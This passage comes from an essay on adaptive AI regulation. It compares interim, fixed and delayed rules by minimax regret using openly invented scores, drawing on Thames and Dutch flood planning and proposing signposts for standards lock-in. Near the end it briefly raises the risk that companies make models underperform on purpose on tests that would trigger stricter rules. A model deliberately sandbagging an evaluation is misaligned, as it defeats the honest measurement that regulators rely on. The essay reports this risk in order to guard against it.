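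England's plan for protecting the Thames Estuary from flooding uses similar ideas and has been through a full revision. Officials check a set of indicators every five years and revise the plan every ten, a cycle that the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* describes. They found that the rise in sea level had accelerated over recent decades and that climate change was wearing out the defences faster. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists what they changed:

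- They have to raise the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier by 2050 instead of 2065.
- They have to choose what will replace the barrier by 2040 instead of 2050.
- They now allow 10 to 15 years to plan the upgrades downstream, where they had allowed five. The deadline for those upgrades is still 2040.

The replacement for the barrier has to be working by 2070, so the earlier choice leaves 30 years for approval and construction instead of 20. The deadline for choosing can therefore fall decades before the danger arrives, and it can move earlier just because planners learn that preparation takes longer. The 2012 plan had also named two preferred replacements, but the review found that the costs and benefits of all the options were now much closer, so officials kept every option open. The cycle has continued since, and in August 2026 the agency added a summary of the 15-year monitoring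 review to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* page.

Dutch experience shows that good monitoring can lead a government to conclude that it must change course, but ministers and parliament still have to find the money. A group of experts tracks eight indicators for the national flood and water programme and reports every year, according to the Delta Programme's *Adaptive delta management*. After the group noticed signs that sea level rise might be accelerating, the responsible minister started a research programme in 2019. Officials also review the whole programme every six years, as the Delta Programme's *The approach* explains. The latest review, presented on 7 September 2026, concluded that staying on the present course was not an option, according to *Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions*, a summary by the regional water authority HHNK. The programme's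 head, Co Verdaas, said that spending had to rise from about 1% of GDP to at least 2%, and that even this would not prevent all the damage, according to Dutch News' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026).

### Comparing three AI rules by regret

Regret is the gap between what a policy achieves in one future and what the best policy for that future would have achieved. Under the minimax regret criterion, a government chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which it can do without estimating how likely each future is. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applied this criterion to climate policy across 100 versions of the models economists use, and found that it favours faster cuts in emissions.

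This example uses invented scores out of 100. A government can fix a detailed AI rule now, wait until 2032, or pass an interim rule with a mandatory review. The window might close in 2028, close in 2035 or stay open. Regrets are in brackets.

| | Closes in 2028 | Closes in 2035 | Stays open | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed rule fixed now | 60 (0) | 60 (20) | 60 (30) | 30 |
| Wait until 2032 | 0 (60) | 80 (0) | 90 (0) | 60 |
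| Interim rule, review works | 50 (10) | 75 (5) | 80 (10) | **10** |
| Interim rule, review never used | 50 (10) | 50 (30) | 50 (40) | 40 |

With a working review, minimax regret favours the interim rule, although that rule doesn't score highest in any of the three futures. Max-min, a more cautious criterion, selects the policy with the best worst score. It would favour the fixed rule, whose worst score is 60 rather than 50, and so give up 15 to 20 points in the other two futures. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) also describes minimax regret as the less conservative of the two criteria.

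If nobody uses the review, the interim rule's largest regret rises to 40 and the fixed rule becomes the best choice. The government's choice of policy should therefore depend on how likely officials are to use the review. If that probability is r, the interim rule scores 50 + 30r on average if the window stays open, and its largest regret is 40 − 30r. This is below the fixed rule's largest regret of 30 only if r is more than a third.

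That is a modest requirement, but a law doesn't meet it just by naming a review date. The EU's yearly reviews of the AI Act, for example, don't oblige anyone to change it.

A government willing to use rough probabilities can learn more from the same table. Let p be the probability that the window closes in 2028, and suppose the other two futures are equally likely. Waiting beats the working interim rule on average if

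85(1 − p) > 50p + 77.5(1 − p),

which means p must be below 7.5/57.5, or about 13%. By a similar calculation, the fixed rule beats the interim rule only if p is above about 64%. Officials who disagree about whether the probability is 20% or 50% can therefore still agree on the interim rule. In the hazard-rate model, a 13% chance of closing in the five years before 2032 corresponds to a rate of about 0.028 a year, so waiting makes sense only for a window that is closing very slowly.

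A table like this can also test whether a policy is "low-regret", a label that is becoming common in AI policy. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 23 recommendations. A low-regret policy must come close to the best choice in every future, including one where AI progress slows or the window never closes. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should make radical efforts to keep regulatory options open. In the example, keeping options open with the interim rule gives up 10 points if the window closes in 2028 and 10 if it never closes. Whether that is a small loss depends on what the points represent.

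### Building the closing date into scenarios

Three closing dates were enough for the example because the exact year matters less than whether it falls before or after the dates in the policy. Waiting until 2032 fails just as badly if the window closes in 2031 as in 2028. Scenario builders should choose closing dates on both sides of the dates in the policies they are testing. A plan to act in 2032 would be in time whether the window closed in 2033 or 2035, so comparing those two dates would not test it.

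Allowing for different closing dates doesn't have to make the exercise much bigger. Adding the closing date as another factor with three options would have tripled the Centre for Future Generations' 512 combinations to 1,536. It would be easier to finish the stories first and then vary each one with an early closing date, a late one and none. Five stories would become fifteen variants, but most would need only a paragraph on what officials could still do.

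Each kind of lock-in also needs its own date. A set of futures might look like this, again with invented dates:

| Future | Agent protocols lock in | First EU standards lock in | Governments lose track of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything early | 2027 | 2029 | 2028, unnoticed |
| Hardware first | Never, because converters work well | 2033 | 2028, in public view |
| Rules first | 2028 | 2029 | Not before 2040 |
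| Nothing locks in | Never | Not before 2040 | Not before 2040 |

Officials can see from such a table that a policy on chip tracking is urgent in two of the four futures, even if the standards are still easy to change. The future in which nothing locks in should include fast AI progress, a combination missing from the existing exercises.

Scenario builders should also say whether anyone notices a window closing. If the government that waits until 2032 could see a 2028 closing coming in time to rush through a rule worth 40 points, its largest regret from waiting would fall from 60 to 20, less than the regret from fixing the detailed rule now. If officials had drafted the emergency rule beforehand and it was worth 55, the largest regret would be only 5, and waiting would beat even the interim rule. Wilkinson and colleagues' advice to draft treaties before a crisis follows the same logic. But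 if the closing is hidden, the draft goes unused and waiting still scores nothing. Barnett expects several of the most important closings to be hidden, so at least one future in any set should give officials no warning.

### Signposts for AI standards

A signpost is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. Suppose a standard becomes too costly to change once K companies depend on it, and that the number of companies doubles every T years. If a revision takes L years and the figures arrive D years late, officials should start when the count reaches

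K / 2^((L + D)/T).

Suppose a standard locks in once 1,000 companies use it, and that number doubles every year. If a revision takes three years and the figures are six months old, officials should start revising when the figures show 88 companies, long before the standard looks entrenched. If the number doubles every six months instead, it would go from 88 to 1,000 in 21 months, half the time officials need. To allow for growth that fast, they would have to start at eight companies, which in practice means starting as soon as the standard is published. CEN and CENELEC have promised roughly this for the AI standards they are hurrying through.

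Each kind of AI standard needs its own measure. The triggers and lead times below are proposals for discussion, with no data behind the exact numbers:

| What could lock in | What to measure | Trigger | Lead time | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent protocol | Hours needed to move a fixed sample of 20 tools to a rival protocol, tested every year | Hours double since the first test | 1 year | Pay for a converter and require it in public contracts |
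| The first version of a harmonised standard | Companies following it, and objections still unanswered | The formula above | 3 years | Revise the standard |
| A compute threshold | Share of models passing a set ability test that fall below the threshold | One in five | 1–2 years | Lower the threshold or add an ability test |
| A standard cited in law | Laws, contracts and rulings that cite one fixed version | Citations in three jurisdictions | 2 years | Supply a model clause that refers to the current version |
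| Chips that governments can't locate | Share of new AI chips sold without secure location reporting | No fall for a year | 2 years or more | Require the feature in the next generation |

Given McCandlish's disclosure about the Claude models, the signpost for compute thresholds has probably already passed its trigger, but California's first official recommendation isn't due until 2027. The porting test would probably give a reassuring result today, and it would detect a loss of flexibility that download counts don't show.

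Two of the Centre for Future Generations' scenario factors would work as signposts for windows that depend on AI capabilities: whether AI research has sped up threefold, and whether anyone can download a model that took more than 10²⁷ operations to train.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) says that the triggers in AI companies' safety frameworks are useful within one company but too narrow for problems that spread between organisations, such as a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems. Mengesha recommends robust decision making for such cases, and triggers based partly on effects on society.

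Under Mengesha's main proposal, a public authority would keep a registry of scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan for every scenario that concerned them, stating what would trigger them to act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies could post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their trigger was met. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared disaster. Cooperation collapsed when players didn't know exactly how much was needed, even among people who wanted it to succeed. An unknown closing date could easily have the same effect on governments, and published plans would at least let each government see what the others intend.

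### Objections to adaptive rules

Support for adaptive rules is growing, though there are several reasons for doubt. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends them as the default for new technologies, including AI, and *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* favours regulation that can start early, expand and respond quickly to change.

The scores are invented, because nobody can measure how good an AI rule will be in 2035, and a table of regrets can make such guesses look more precise than they are. The table is mainly useful for showing how wrong the guesses would have to be to change the decision. In the example, all three scores for the interim rule could be almost 20 points too high, and its largest regret would still be the smallest of any option.

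That doesn't protect against a badly chosen list of options. Suppose somebody adds an emergency rule worth 100 if the window closes in 2028 and nothing otherwise. Its largest regret is 90, so it is a poor choice. But it raises the best possible result for 2028, which increases the fixed rule's largest regret to 40 and the interim rule's to 50. The fixed rule is now the best choice because of an option that the government would never adopt. Analysts should publish the whole table and leave out options that nobody could carry out.

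The list of futures can mislead in the same way. Charles Manski, Alan Sanstad and Stephen DeCanio used minimax regret to compare climate policies across six leading climate models. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) points out that none of the six is guaranteed to be correct, and adds a residual state for the possibilities left out. For AI rules, that state might include a disaster that reopens every question, or a new technology that makes the rule irrelevant. Officials can't score such a future with confidence, but they can check which policies would leave them with staff, money and legal authority if it arrived.

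**Signposts may come too late.** In *An integrated view on the uncertainties of sea-level rise*, Hermans, de Winter and colleagues (2025) consider it an open question whether useful early warnings exist for major instabilities in the climate, and they think researchers need to study how institutions would respond to a warning. Flood planners face this uncertainty even with more than a century of sea measurements, and AI has a much shorter record. Mengesha adds that false alarms damage a warning system's credibility, missed signals let harm build up, and indicators decay into occasional check-ins unless somebody keeps funding them.

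A signpost can be useful without being very reliable, as long as it arrives before the decision. Suppose the chance of an early closing, in 2028, is 13%, and that waiting and passing the interim rule both score about 74 points on average. A signpost gives a warning in 80% of the futures with an early closing, but also in 20% of the others. After a warning, the chance of an early closing rises to about 37%, and the government should pass the interim rule. Without a warning, the chance falls below 4%, and the government should wait. Following the signpost raises the average score to about 78.

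When the closing date is hidden, planners may have no signpost to watch for, so a fixed date is safer. For example, a legislature could require new chips to report their location from 2028 unless officials show before then that tracking is still possible without such reports. The burden of proof then falls on those who want to wait. The drawback is that the government will sometimes impose a requirement that turns out to be unnecessary.

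**Companies may delay preparing for a rule that could change.** *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024), which supports adaptive rules, lists regulatory uncertainty among their risks, along with weak oversight and capture by industry. A company that expects a looser rule next year has reason to put off spending on compliance. Legislators can reduce the problem by limiting how a rule may change. For example, a law could let officials move a compute threshold only between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, at most once a year and with twelve months' notice. A developer could then prepare for the whole range. If AI develops so that no threshold in that range makes sense, officials would have to go back to the legislature, so the limits also need review, but less often than the threshold.

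**Every review is another chance to lobby.** AlgorithmWatch and its partners already worry about this with the AI Act. If lobbyists had a one-in-ten chance of gutting a rule at each review, they would probably succeed within seven years if reviews were yearly, and within about 21 years if reviews came every three years. Frequent reviews are therefore best for narrow technical values that go out of date quickly, and a poor idea for the basic duties.

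It also matters what happens when a review ends in disagreement. If a weak interim rule stays in place, companies that like it only have to prevent agreement. A rule that becomes stricter on a set date unless officials decide otherwise would make those companies argue their case in public. Mengesha proposes that an independent panel with rotating members choose the scenarios and auditing criteria, which would make the process harder to capture. Mengesha also expects companies to resist fixed triggers, because vagueness preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors.

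Companies might also react to a signpost by training models to just below a threshold, or by making them perform badly on the test that would trigger a stricter rule. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* warns of circumvention and political backlash, and advises regulators to prepare to cope with harm as well as try to prevent it. Fixed rules are also open to evasion and lobbying, and companies have longer to learn their weak points. But an adaptive rule depends more on honest measurement, so the people who assess the signposts should not work for the companies whose duties depend on them.
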